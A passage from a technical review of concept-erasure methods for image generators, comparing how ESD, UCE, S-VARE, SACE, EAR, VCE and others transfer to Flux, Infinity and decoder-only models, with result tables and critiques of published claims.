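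Whether ESD survives this is a matter of open disagreement. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its Flux experiments as incompatible, on the ground that ESD works on predicted noise while Flux predicts a vector field. The objection holds for the original code but not for the idea. In flow matching, the noisy latent is a mixture $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ of picture and noise, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ (some authors reverse the sign). It follows that $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$. For two predictions on the same latent, $z_t$ cancels:

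$$\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing = (1-t)\,(v_c - v_\varnothing).$$

The difference that isolates the concept keeps its direction and changes only in length. Negative guidance therefore works on velocities, and other groups have used it that way.

*EraseAnything* (2025), by Gao, Lu and colleagues, is the best-known example. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the loss in *EraseAnything* has two parts. The first is ESD's loss, with velocities in place of noise. The second suppresses attention at the text positions of the concept, much as Forget-Me-Not does, though Flux has no separate cross-attention layer. Both parts are used within a two-level scheme in which the lower level erases the target concepts and the upper level preserves unrelated ones. ESD's subtraction therefore carried over with a change of variable, while adapting the attention loss required knowing which positions in the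 joint sequence held the concept.

*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares methods on Flux.1-dev when each had to remove three objects at once. The figures here are averages over its ten combinations. In its column headings, "CA(M)" and "EA" very probably stand for model-based concept ablation and EraseAnything.

| Method on Flux.1-dev | Accuracy on the erased objects (lower is better) | Accuracy on other objects (higher is better) |
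|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87.9% | not given |
| Concept ablation, "CA(M)" | 1.9% | 61.3% |
| ESD | 23.0% | 68.5% |
| EraseAnything, "EA" | 20.7% | 55.2% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 3.4% | 72.4% |

The last method steers generation without training, by correcting the velocity as the image is generated. It comes from the people who ran the test, so its lead deserves some caution. The other rows are more informative about transfer. Concept ablation, which only requires two predictions to agree, removed almost everything, although it damaged other objects. ESD was erratic. It left nothing of garbage trucks, gas pumps and parachutes but had a residual accuracy of 68% on bananas, Siamese cats and geese. EraseAnything erased only slightly more than plain ESD and preserved less, so on this evidence a method designed for Flux had no clear advantage over an adapted older one.

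Closed-form edits have a different problem on Flux, because they need a layer that only text passes through. *Double Projections* therefore applies its own edit and UCE's to the embedding layers instead of the attention blocks, which also avoids interference from the positional encoding. Its own edit takes seconds and brings recognition of all ten tested objects close to zero. The paper calls such edits architecture-agnostic, as does *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which uses UCE as a baseline. That second paper rules out MACE, a successor to UCE that adds training for each concept, for autoregressive models because MACE needs a diffusion schedule. The formula does work on any linear layer, but "architecture-agnostic" is misleading about location, since on Flux the edit had to move to a different part of the model. A claim that a closed-form method "works on"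 a new architecture is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which matrix the researchers edited and what else passes through it.

*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) replaces the per-step targets of ESD and concept ablation with a loss that compares only the distributions of finished images. Training backpropagates from the final output through every generation step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them step by step (gradient checkpointing). It also learns a mask that switches off individual neurons. The paper reports robust erasure with little interference in the generation process. The method doesn't need steps that training can sample separately, but every operation from the first step to the last must be differentiable. Denoising meets this requirement, but drawing a discrete token doesn't, because a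 small change in the logits either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with another.

Even among denoising models, how well erasure works depends on the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested one method, which finds and alters the neurons that respond to a concept, on five diffusion and flow-matching models. The mean erasure rate over six concepts ranged from 74.6% to 96.8% across the models. This 22-point gap between similar models is a useful benchmark for claims about less similar architectures.

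### Methods and assumptions

In the table, "text-only matrices" means key and value matrices that no image position uses. "Stable word vectors" means a word has nearly the same vector in a user's prompt as in the edit. The last two columns cover predictions that can be added and subtracted, and training that can work on one generation step at a time.

| Method | What it changes | Text-only matrices | Stable word vectors | Predictions that add and subtract | Separate training steps |
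|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Key and value matrices | Needed | Needed | Not needed | No training |
| UCE | Key and value matrices; embedding layers on Flux | Needed, or another layer that only text passes through | Needed | Not needed | No training |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention weights | Needed to confine the effect to the prompt | Helpful, since training uses one short prompt | Needed | Needed |
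| ESD-u | All U-Net weights except cross-attention | Needed only to draw the boundary | Less important | Needed | Needed |
| Concept ablation | Key and value matrices, text embedding or whole U-Net | Needed only for the first option | Less important, since training uses many prompts | Only a distance between two predictions | Needed |
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention weights | Needed as designed; the loss itself needs attention maps for each word | Needed, with known word positions | Not needed | Needed |
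| SLD | Nothing; corrects the prediction at run time | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, element by element | No training |
| EraseAnything | Weights of Flux | Not needed | Only known word positions | Needed, as velocities | Needed |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | A mask over neurons | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but gradients must pass through all steps |

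## Moving the methods to Infinity, a token-based generator with cross-attention

Infinity's cross-attention layers have key and value matrices used only for text, so UCE's formula applies unchanged. Porting ESD or concept ablation mainly requires choosing a replacement for the noise prediction. Zhong and colleagues tried all three methods on the two-billion-parameter version. In their tests, UCE hardly worked, while ESD and concept ablation removed the concepts but damaged much else. A loss they designed for Infinity's binary digits did far better. Other groups have since rerun parts of the comparison and got weaker results.

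### Why errors build up from scale to scale

On Stable Diffusion, ESD and concept ablation compare noise predictions on the same noisy latent. With $c^*$ for a prompt that names the concept and $c$ for a neutral one, the obvious translation to Infinity compares token probabilities at each scale instead:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}_k\left[\lVert p_{\theta^*}(R_k \mid R_{<k}, c^*) - p_\theta(R_k \mid R_{<k}, c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

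where $\theta^*$ is the student, $\theta$ the teacher and $R_k$ the grid of tokens at scale $k$. When Zhong and colleagues trained Infinity this way, its images collapsed. They explain the difference by the independence of the training steps. A diffusion model can practise on one noise level without affecting the examples it sees at another, whereas each of Infinity's grids depends on all the coarser ones.

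This dependence is strict in Infinity because each grid encodes only what the coarser grids missed. Suppose a feature at some position should end up at 0.7, and the teacher gets there with 0.5 from the coarse grids and 0.2 from the next. If training has shifted the student's coarse grids to 0.9, copying the teacher's 0.2 gives 1.1, whereas the right correction is −0.2. So a student can match the teacher at every scale separately and still produce the wrong picture.

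VARE, the training framework in the study, solves this by fixing the visual prefix. The original model first generates an image from the neutral prompt. Both models then receive the coarser grids of that image, $R^{c}_{<k}$, at every scale:

$$L_{\text{VARE}} = \mathbb{E}_k\left[\lVert p_{\theta^*}(R_k \mid R^{c}_{<k}, c^*) - p_\theta(R_k \mid R^{c}_{<k}, c)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

One training pair consists of a prompt describing a woman bathing naked in a hot spring and a neutral version in which she wears a bikini. The student reads the "naked" prompt, but its prefix comes from the bikini picture, and it has to continue that picture as the teacher would. Since the two models differ only in the prompt they read, the student can reach the target by changing its response to "naked". Zhong and colleagues also tried a prefix from the original model's picture for the "naked" prompt. This reduced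 the collapse but didn't prevent it, because the prefix and the target then belonged to different images.

The fixed prefix creates a gap between training and use. When the erased model runs by itself, it continues from the coarser grids it generated, rather than from the grids of a neutral picture as in training. Those grids resemble the training ones only if the coarsest already look as they would for the neutral prompt. The early scales therefore probably matter more than the later ones, although VARE treats all scales equally.

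### S-VARE: training on binary digits

VARE's squared error treats probabilities as if they were noise values. S-VARE, the full method, keeps the neutral prefix but replaces the loss. It rounds the teacher's predictions for the neutral prompt to digits, $\hat R_k$, and trains the student with binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct digit. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 0.92 when it is 0.4.

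A filter then removes tokens that are already close enough. A digit counts as wrong if its loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss of a coin toss, and a token enters the training loss only if more than 25% of its digits are wrong. With 32 digits per token, that means nine or more. Zhong and colleagues chose 25% to stay within what Infinity's self-correction can handle, since its original training flipped up to 30% of the digits. The erasure loss is

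$$L_{\text{FCE}} = -\sum_{k} F_k \odot \log p_{\theta^*}(\hat R_k \mid R^{c}_{<k}, c^*),$$

with $F_k$ equal to 1 for the tokens that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would make the correct digits less likely.)

The preservation loss gives both models the neutral prompt and penalises any change in the student's answer:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(R_k \mid R^{c}_{<k}, c)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\theta^*}(R_k \mid R^{c}_{<k}, c)\big).$$

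The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the full probabilities instead of rounded digits. The two losses have equal weight. Training uses 50 prompt pairs written by a language model and runs for 500 iterations on one graphics card. It updates the cross-attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately. For nudity, every concept prompt contains the word "naked" and none contains a synonym.

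When churches were erased with VARE's squared error, a classifier still recognised a church in 9.8% of images prompted to show one, and recognised other objects in 68.9% of the images prompted to show them. The filtered cross-entropy changed these figures to 4.1% and 73.5%, and adding the preservation loss gave 4.4% and 75.7%. The filter seems to help little. On Ring-A-Bell, 7.2% of prompts still produced nudity without filtering and 7.4% did at the 25% threshold, with FIDs of 33.6 and 32.8. Stricter filtering raised the share of prompts that produced nudity to 21.7% at a threshold of 50% and 40.2% at 75%. Most of the improvement over plain VARE therefore probably comes from training on digits.

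Zhong and colleagues also swapped the two formulas, using the divergence to erase and the cross-entropy to preserve. The model could no longer follow ordinary prompts and produced artefacts and blocks of colour. They argue that the divergence constrains the student too tightly when the aim is to change its output, which disrupts Infinity's self-correction, while the cross-entropy is too loose to preserve the other outputs. This is plausible, since rounding discards the teacher's confidence. But they swapped both losses at once and present only sample images, so it's unclear which change caused the failure.

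Another experiment varied the trained layers. The results appear to come from Ring-A-Bell, where 75.9% of prompts succeeded against the unmodified model.

| Trained layers | Successful prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 13.7% | 33.5 | 29.8 |
| Cross-attention | 9.1% | 33.9 | 30.7 |
| Self-attention and feed-forward | 10.2% | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Cross-attention and feed-forward | 7.4% | 32.8 | 31.3 |
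| All three | 7.1% | 33.1 | 31.0 |

Cross-attention is the best single component to train, which fits its role in combining text and image, but training self-attention alone also removed most of the nudity. Fine-tuning on Infinity therefore benefits from cross-attention but doesn't depend on it, whereas UCE can't make its edit without a matrix that handles only text.

### How the ported methods compared

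All the ported methods that involve training use VARE's neutral prefix. Zhong and colleagues state that these methods can't otherwise be applied to models like Infinity, so "ESD-x" below means ESD's loss used within VARE. Their ESD-x trains the cross-attention and feed-forward layers, while their ESD-u trains the self-attention and feed-forward layers. Forget-Me-Not penalises attention to the concept's words, as it does on Stable Diffusion.

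Concept ablation has a model-based version and a noise-based version. The model-based version uses the student's own prediction for the neutral prompt as its target. Directly translating the noise-based version failed because training Infinity to match Gaussian noise destroyed its ability to generate images from text. The researchers therefore used the teacher's tokens for the neutral prompt as the target, which makes this version identical to plain VARE.

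The nudity columns show how many body parts NudeNet detected in images generated by explicitly prompting for nudity. "Ordinary" body parts are those, such as feet, that the model should still be able to draw. The remaining columns show recognition rates from separate experiments on churches and Van Gogh's style.

| Method on Infinity-2B | Sensitive body parts | Ordinary body parts | Churches | Other objects | Van Gogh's style |
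|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 158 | 112 | 94.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| UCE | 122 | 100 | 92.8% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 22 | 8 | 12.2% | 60.5% | 34.4% |
| ESD-u | 21 | 2 | 4.2% | 50.3% | 14.6% |
| ESD-x | 26 | 6 | 3.8% | 58.1% | 16.2% |
| Concept ablation, model-based | 20 | 10 | 8.2% | 66.2% | 12.8% |
| Concept ablation, noise-based (plain VARE) | 32 | 34 | 9.8% | 68.9% | 18.4% |
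| S-VARE | 5 | 57 | 4.4% | 75.7% | 8.2% |

Every trained port removed about 80% or more of the sensitive detections, so erasure carried over to Infinity, but precision did not. ESD-x removed slightly more churches than S-VARE, but it lowered recognition of other objects by 18 points, compared with 0.3 for S-VARE. Detections of ordinary body parts are harder to interpret, because a picture of a dressed person also shows fewer bellies and armpits. A successful edit should therefore reduce these detections somewhat, but a fall from 112 to 2 means that ESD-u either stopped drawing recognisable people for these prompts or covered them almost completely. Across ten object classes erased one at a time, S-VARE lowered average recognition of the erased class from 77.9% to 2.5%, and that of other classes from 77.9% to 76.9%.

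Zhong and colleagues, who designed S-VARE, also adapted all of its competitors, and some of their choices put the older methods at a disadvantage. Their port of ESD subtracts probabilities. If the teacher gives a digit a probability of 0.9 with the concept and 0.3 without it, ESD's target at $\eta = 1$ is $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$, which is not a valid probability. The same subtraction on logits gives a valid target of about 0.02. Zhong and colleagues note that adding and subtracting probabilities often makes generation collapse, but they didn't test the version with logits. Their version of ESD-x also trains the feed-forward layers, although the variant was originally meant to train only the layers where the prompt enters.

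The ports have no preservation loss either, although concept ablation originally included one. The missing loss explains only a small part of S-VARE's lead, because recognition of other objects was still 73.5% when S-VARE ran without its own preservation loss. Leaving it out may have hurt concept ablation more, however.

### Why did UCE fail?

UCE did worst of the methods on Infinity, although Infinity had looked most suitable for it. UCE reduced recognition of churches to 8.4% on Stable Diffusion, but recognition was still 92.8% on Infinity. Zhong and colleagues think it failed because the T5 text encoder and the visual transformer are robust to changes in word embeddings.

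The part of this explanation about T5 doesn't fit how UCE works. UCE leaves the encoder's input alone and changes matrices that come after the encoder, so T5 can't correct the change. The transformer's later layers could in principle compensate, but then the images should have stayed much the same. Instead, the nudity edit clearly affected the output without removing the concept. The CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 26.4, the largest drop of any method in the comparison.

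Results from another port suggest that tuning is the explanation. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering Infinity, applied UCE to the cross-attention layers of the same two-billion-parameter model. The model's CLIP score hardly changed, from 30.77 to 30.56, but the erasure results varied by concept. For cartoon characters, the paper scored how well images still matched a description of the erased character. Characters that had not been erased scored about 32. UCE lowered the score to 22.50 for Pikachu, about as far as any method tested, but only to 28.49 for SpongeBob. It had the best balance of removal and preservation for Mickey Mouse, but one of the worst for Snoopy. If the transformer were generally robust, it should have resisted all four edits.

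The UCE port by Wang and colleagues failed on nudity. On the sexual prompts in I2P, NudeNet's detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303. Its total detections fell from 1,042 to 646, but most of that reduction came from armpits, which fell from 485 to 104. RECE, another closed-form method, lowered detections of exposed female breasts only to 242.

Contextual word vectors explain this pattern better. T5 reads a sentence in both directions, so in a prompt about a woman bathing naked, the vectors for "woman" and "bathing" can also encode some of the nudity. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so a word's vector reflects only that word and the ones before it. An edit computed from a short phrase may therefore cover less of the concept on Infinity than on Stable Diffusion. This probably affects a distinctive name such as Pikachu less than an idea that many words can express.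 The results of the trained ports also fit this explanation, since those ports were trained on 50 pairs of complete sentences and succeeded through the same cross-attention layers. But context doesn't easily explain why SpongeBob was so much harder than Pikachu. How T5 splits each name into tokens might matter, but neither study tested this.

UCE also leaves Infinity's starting vector, an average of the prompt's text vectors, untouched. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, provide indirect evidence of how much this vector contributes to a concept's appearance. They scored each combination of layer, scale and image position in the eight-billion-parameter Infinity by how much it draws from the concept's words. In the top 5% of combinations, they replaced the text vectors with those of a neutral prompt during generation. Nudity detections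 fell from 211 to 55. They describe making the replacement only in cross-attention, so the starting vector evidently couldn't sustain the concept by itself in most images. But FID also rose from 29.32 to 52.42, so damage to the images may account for some of the drop in detections.

On this evidence, the port by Zhong and colleagues probably edited the wrong vectors or struck a bad balance between the concepts to edit and those to keep. They publish the formula but not the words they used for each set of concepts. None of these studies measures whether, for complete prompts, the edited matrices give the concept's words the same keys and values as the replacement, which would help to settle the question.

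### SACE: training only on the first scale

In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a more radical approach to Infinity's coarse-to-fine order. Their method, scale-aware concept erasure, applies its erasure loss only to the first grid, which has a single cell, and a preservation loss to the next three grids. It trains the query matrices in cross-attention and leaves the key and value matrices that UCE edits unchanged.

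The target combines logits from the two prompts:

$$t = (1-\eta)\,z(c^*) + \eta\,z(c),$$

where $z(c^*)$ are the logits for the concept prompt and $z(c)$ those for the neutral one. At $\eta = 1$ the target equals the neutral logits, and at higher values it lies beyond them, as in ESD. Training that pushes logits away from their usual values can leave many digits near 50:50, and the sampler then draws them almost at random. SACE therefore adds a penalty whenever the entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, exceeds 0.4. If the entropy is per digit and in natural units, that limit corresponds to odds of about 86 to 14.

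Yang and colleagues justify the choice of scale by tracing attention to the word "nude" during generation. At each scale, they subtract the attention carried over from the previous one and keep only increases. The word receives a share of 0.045 at the first scale, nothing new at the next three, and about one ten-thousandth of the initial amount after that. They also note that the single cell at the first scale covers the whole picture, or 4,096 positions on the finest grid, while a cell at the fourth scale covers about 114. They conclude, in what they call an axiom, that a concept is irrevocably locked in at the first scale.

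The measurement doesn't establish this. It counts only increases, so it would also give zero if every later grid attended to "nude" exactly as strongly as the first. The curve also comes from a single prompt. Wang and colleagues' results are direct evidence against the axiom. Their steering method skips the first two scales, where they found that intervention changes the whole composition, and acts on the third to the eighth. It still reduced detections on Infinity-2B from 1,042 to 182, which couldn't have happened if the first cell had already determined the outcome.

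There is good evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that the early scales matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that a linear classifier separates safe from unsafe images most easily when it uses the logits of the early scales. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signals they target lie in the first two scales. But scale alone is a poor guide to where to train. When Jiang and colleagues chose by scale alone, 159 of 211 detections remained and FID rose to 48.24. Choosing by layer, scale and position together left 75 detections, with an FID of 29.90.

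SACE's ablations are hard to interpret for another reason. When training covered only the first scale, 44.56% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded, compared with 55.79% for the first two scales and 51.58% for all scales. But when training extends beyond the first scale, the erasure loss competes with a preservation loss on the second to fourth scales, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends sharply on the weight of that preservation loss, with success rates of 51.93%, 61.75% and 44.56% at weights of 0, 1 and 2. The default setting has the lowest success rate in each sweep, and the sweeps use the same 285 prompts as the headline comparison, so the headline figure probably overstates the method's effectiveness.

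Restricting the loss to one scale doesn't restrict the edit to that scale. Infinity uses the same query matrices at every scale, so a change learned on the first cell also alters how later grids attend to the prompt. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that fine textures are mathematically certain to stay untouched. Their general image quality did hold up, with an FID of 25.3 before the nudity edit and 23.5 after it.

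### S-VARE in other hands

The SACE paper contains the first independent rerun of S-VARE, on the eight-billion-parameter Infinity. Jiang and colleagues also reran it on that model. The table gives each result before and after the edit. For the rerun by Jiang and colleagues, sensitive detections are the sum of their counts for female and male body parts.

| Measure | S-VARE, Zhong and colleagues, 2B | S-VARE, Yang and colleagues, 8B | S-VARE, Jiang and colleagues, 8B | SACE, Yang and colleagues, 8B |
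|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detections on I2P | 362 → 97 | 282 → 152 | 191 → 78 | 282 → 71 |
| Successful Ring-A-Bell prompts | 75.9% → 7.4% | 67.4% → 69.1% | not tested | 67.4% → 44.6% |
| Churches recognised | 94.2% → 4.4% | 97.0% → 88.0% | not tested | 97.0% → 65.0% |
| Other objects recognised | 76.0% → 75.7% | 73.2% → 71.7% | not tested | 73.2% → 67.7% |
| Van Gogh's style recognised | 76% → 8% | 64% → 46% | not tested | 64% → 8% |

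In the SACE comparison, S-VARE does little to remove nudity. People judging 100 images per method found nudity in 80.9% of S-VARE's, compared with 17.5% of SACE's and 97.7% of the unmodified model's. SACE clearly outperforms S-VARE in the SACE researchers' own tests, but it erases far fewer churches than S-VARE did in its original study and damages other objects more.

Part of the gap may come from the larger model, but Yang and colleagues probably also trained S-VARE too weakly in their rerun. They had to rebuild the method from its description because the code wasn't public at the time. They stored each method's changes as LoRA, small matrices added to the original weights, and multiplied them during generation by a factor they chose for each method (2 for S-VARE on nudity and 4 for SACE). In the rerun, S-VARE left the CLIP score unchanged at 31.6 and gave a slightly better FID than the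 unmodified model, as one would expect from an edit that changed very little.

The other rerun supports this reading, with a 59% reduction in sensitive detections on a model of the same size. The two papers share an author, Nanxiang Jiang, yet Jiang and colleagues don't include SACE among their comparisons. Zhong and colleagues have now released their code, so others can test the original implementation on both model sizes. Until someone does, the reduction from 158 sensitive detections to 5 is best treated as the developers' own result on explicit prompts, and the reduction on I2P is best treated as about half to three quarters.

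The older methods vary just as much between groups. Wang and colleagues found that ESD-u reduced sensitive detections from 314 to 88, while ESD-x reduced them only to 149. Yang and colleagues trained both on the first scale only and found the reverse, with ESD-x cutting detections from 282 to 77 and ESD-u raising them to 350. Yang and colleagues also considered UCE's exact closed-form solution intractable for a model of this size, so the "UCE" in the SACE paper trains the cross-attention outputs by gradient descent instead. However, the size of the matrix that UCE has to invert depends on the length of the text vectors, not on the number of transformer blocks, and Wang and colleagues did apply closed-form edits to the smaller Infinity.

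Two ports of MACE, UCE's successor, provide some outside support for VARE's neutral prefix. The port by Wang and colleagues ruined the model, giving an FID of 120.3. Jiang and colleagues supplied the neutral tokens during training and got a usable model, which cut detections from 211 to 103 and had an FID of 31.05. But the ports also differ in other ways, including model size. Wang and colleagues also produced working versions of ESD and don't mention VARE, so the claim that no diffusion method can run on Infinity without VARE looks too strong.

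Jiang and colleagues' method builds on the neutral prefix and restricts training to the 5% of locations that respond most to the concept. Compared with their rerun of S-VARE, it lowered total nudity detections only from 82 to 75, but it cut training time from 35 minutes to 6 and memory use from 65 to 40 gigabytes. They also ran EAR, which Fan and colleagues designed for the decoder-only Janus-Pro, on Infinity-8B. EAR removed 23% of the detections and raised FID from 29.32 to 94.99.

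## Moving the methods to decoder-only generators, which have no cross-attention

Decoder-only generators such as Janus-Pro, Liquid, Emu3-Gen and LlamaGen have no key and value matrices reserved for text, so UCE's edit has no direct counterpart in them. No closed-form erasure appears to have been published for any model of this kind. Fine-tuning has worked better, although the first port of ESD spoiled the images and missed obvious synonyms. A later port kept ESD's negative guidance but changed most of the rest of the method. In its developers' tests, it removed most nudity and nearly all Coca-Cola logos.

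### Why UCE's edit has no direct counterpart

In a decoder-only generator every position $i$ in the sequence has a vector $h_i$, and each layer computes

$$k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i,$$

whether the position holds a word of the prompt or a piece of the picture. Janus-Pro generates 576 visual tokens per image, so a prompt of twelve tokens supplies about 2% of the vectors that pass through these matrices. An edit that redirects "Coca-Cola" would therefore shift similar image vectors too, and because later visual tokens read the altered keys and values, the disturbance would spread through the picture.

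One possible repair is to add visual tokens to UCE's list of vectors to preserve. But if text and image vectors point in largely the same directions inside the model, the least-squares solution can only compromise between erasing the word and keeping the picture intact. In a model that also takes images as input and generates text, the list would have to cover photographs and ordinary sentences too.

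Decoder-only generators still have a text-only component, the text embedding table that turns each prompt token into its first vector. UCE edits the embedding layers on Flux, and the same could conceivably be done here. But the model also uses this table when it answers questions, so changing the entries for "Coca-Cola" would affect its answers too. Kumari and colleagues also found that when they trained only the embedding on Stable Diffusion, misspelled prompts could still produce the erased concept.

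Identifying the vectors that represent the concept is also harder. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tests Liquid and Janus-Pro with questions that describe an object without naming it, and checks whether pictures made from the models' internal states contain the object. In Liquid, from layer 22 onwards, pictures made from tokens after the description showed the object for 10 or 11 of 13 questions, mostly when made from the question mark or formatting tokens. In Janus-Pro, pictures made from later tokens showed the object for at most one of six questions. The samples are tiny, but the Liquid result suggests that an edit computed from a concept's name could miss places where the model represents the concept.

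Language models have their own closed-form editors, such as MEMIT, which change a fact by solving for new weights in the feed-forward layers, where each position is processed separately. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on image generators in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, applying MEMIT and two related editors, PMET and AlphaEdit, to three models that handle both text and images. For example, they might edit a model to complete "an apple is" with "blue", then ask for a picture of an apple without mentioning a colour. The best combination of editor and model gave the edited answer in text in 76.3% of cases, but the picture matched it in only 18.5%.

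Gao and colleagues trace the gap to the connection between the language model, which reads the prompt, and the separate diffusion transformer, which generates the image. An edit large enough to change the language model's next word may barely change the diffusion transformer's input. When the edited model wrote out the new fact before generating the image, PMET's accuracy on one model, Ovis-U1, rose from 9.7% to 28.3%.

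These results show that a changed text answer can't be used as evidence of a changed picture. They don't show what would happen on Liquid, where one transformer produces both words and visual tokens. The test is also stricter than erasure, because the picture has to show the new fact, while an erased model only has to stop showing the old one.

### EAR: updates over windows of tokens

Fan and colleagues published EAR, an erasure fine-tuning method for Janus-Pro, in June 2025. They began with a direct port of ESD. ESD trains Stable Diffusion on a randomly chosen denoising step, so the port trained Janus-Pro on randomly chosen image patches. The images lost local coherence, and a model trained to forget "nudity" still responded to "naked" as before. The evidence is sample images rather than a measured rate.

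They give three reasons for the failure: the model has no cross-attention; it works patch by patch, so updating one token can break its relation to its neighbours; and a language model represents meaning so finely that a single word can't stand for a whole concept. Later results, described below, cast doubt on the third reason.

EAR replaces the single word with pairs of prompts, one containing the target and one with a surrogate in its place. The stated goal is ESD's formula with the surrogate prompt where ESD has the empty one:

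$$h_\theta(p_{\text{tar}}) \leftarrow h_{\theta^*}(p_{\text{sur}}) - \eta\,\big[h_{\theta^*}(p_{\text{tar}}) - h_{\theta^*}(p_{\text{sur}})\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the frozen teacher, $\theta$ is the student, and $h$ is the internal predictions from which Janus-Pro derives its visual tokens. For churches and Van Gogh's style, six language models wrote the prompt pairs. The researchers then generated an image from each prompt and discarded pairs in which the target image didn't show the concept or the surrogate image still did.

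Two devices limit the damage from individual tokens. The first divides the sequence into consecutive windows and adds up the error over each window $W$ before updating any weights:

$$L_W = \sum_{t \in W} \lVert h_t^{\text{student}} - h_t^{\text{surrogate}} \rVert_2^2.$$

The second discards the update if $L_W$ is below 0.05, so a window that looks much the same under both prompts, such as a patch of sky above the church, does not affect training.

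The EAR paper describes its loss inconsistently. The window formula matches the surrogate and contains no negative guidance, but the settings list a guidance factor of 1, and another passage describes a cross-entropy between patches. The released code is therefore a better guide than the paper for reproducing EAR.

Training takes 50 steps, each with a new prompt, and changes five of the model's 30 transformer layers. Erasure was too weak with four layers and damaged unrelated concepts with eight or ten. Processing patches in their normal order worked better than sampling them at random.

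The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Janus-Pro's tokens form a 24×24 grid, so these windows cover about four rows, two rows and one row. Fan and colleagues suggest that the best length increases with the area a concept occupies, except that styles need shorter windows. The exception is awkward because a painter's style covers the whole image. In practice, each new concept requires its own search for the best length.

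| Concept erased from Janus-Pro with EAR | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% | 24.8% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Churches | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

The nudity test was harder than the other two. Its 1,539 prompts rely on metaphor and implication, and the training prompts came from an existing dataset without the filtering step. A quarter of the test prompts still produced nudity. Fan and colleagues call the loss of image quality moderate, but FID doubled.

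They also noticed that Janus-Pro generated nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many of the nudity prompts, both before and after erasure. They suspect that the model produces a memorised image when it can't interpret a prompt. If so, some of the pictures counted as safe in either column are there because the model failed to interpret the prompt.

### VCE: preference training on pairs of images

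The second method uses no negative guidance. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) works with LlamaGen and trains on pairs of finished pictures, one with the concept and one without.

Erasing Van Gogh's style starts with LlamaGen generating pictures in that style. A vision-language model describes everything in each picture, identifies the parts that belong to the unwanted concept, and writes a new caption without them. LlamaGen then generates a second picture from the new caption. If the first shows a starry night over a village in Van Gogh's style, the second should show a starry night over a village in some other style. This pair isolates the style, whereas replacing the second picture with an arbitrary harmless one would also teach the model to forget the village.

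Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for teaching language models to prefer one answer over another. It compares the student with the frozen original model and rewards the student for raising the relative probability of the preferred picture $x^+$ and lowering that of the rejected picture $x^-$:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{N}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_{\theta^*}(x^+ \mid c)} - \frac{\beta}{N}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_{\theta^*}(x^- \mid c)}\right)\right].$$

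The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $N$ is the number of visual tokens. This loss suits a token-based generator because an image's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

Standard DPO does not divide by the number of tokens $N$, and training collapsed when it was used. A picture's log-probability is a sum over hundreds of tokens, so small shifts add up. If each of 256 tokens shifts by 0.02, the sum shifts by 5.1 while the average shifts by only 0.02. At a fixed resolution all pictures have the same number of tokens, so averaging has the same effect as using a much smaller $\beta$, though Han and colleagues present it as a new loss. Someone porting DPO to another generator could start by lowering $\beta$.

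During training, VCE also deletes each word of the prompt with some probability. When it deletes "Van Gogh", the model can learn only from the difference between the pictures, which should make the erasure depend less on exact wording.

For artists, the researchers measured how closely pictures matched a description of the erased style. Erasing Andy Warhol lowered this score from 27.24 to 21.74, while the score of other artists' pictures against their own prompts fell only from 27.37 to 26.92. Plain fine-tuning and standard DPO both left Warhol at 25.14. Random deletion lowered the score to 24.43, and averaging, which amounts to a change in $\beta$, accounted for the rest of the gain, which was most of it. The careful image pairs mattered more for preservation. When the researchers replaced the preferred pictures with ones generated from an empty prompt, the score for other artists dropped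 to 25.18.

In the object experiments, CLIP had to assign each picture to one of five classes, so a picture with no recognisable object would be assigned to the erased class by chance about 20% of the time. Averaged over the five experiments, VCE lowered recognition of the erased class to 14.6% and kept recognition of the others at 82.8%. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer unsafe prompts with safe pictures, gave 22.6% and 84.1%. Since 22.6% is close to chance, the simpler method had already erased about as much as the test can detect. Han and colleagues counter that its pictures for erased objects were often meaningless, which classification can't reveal.

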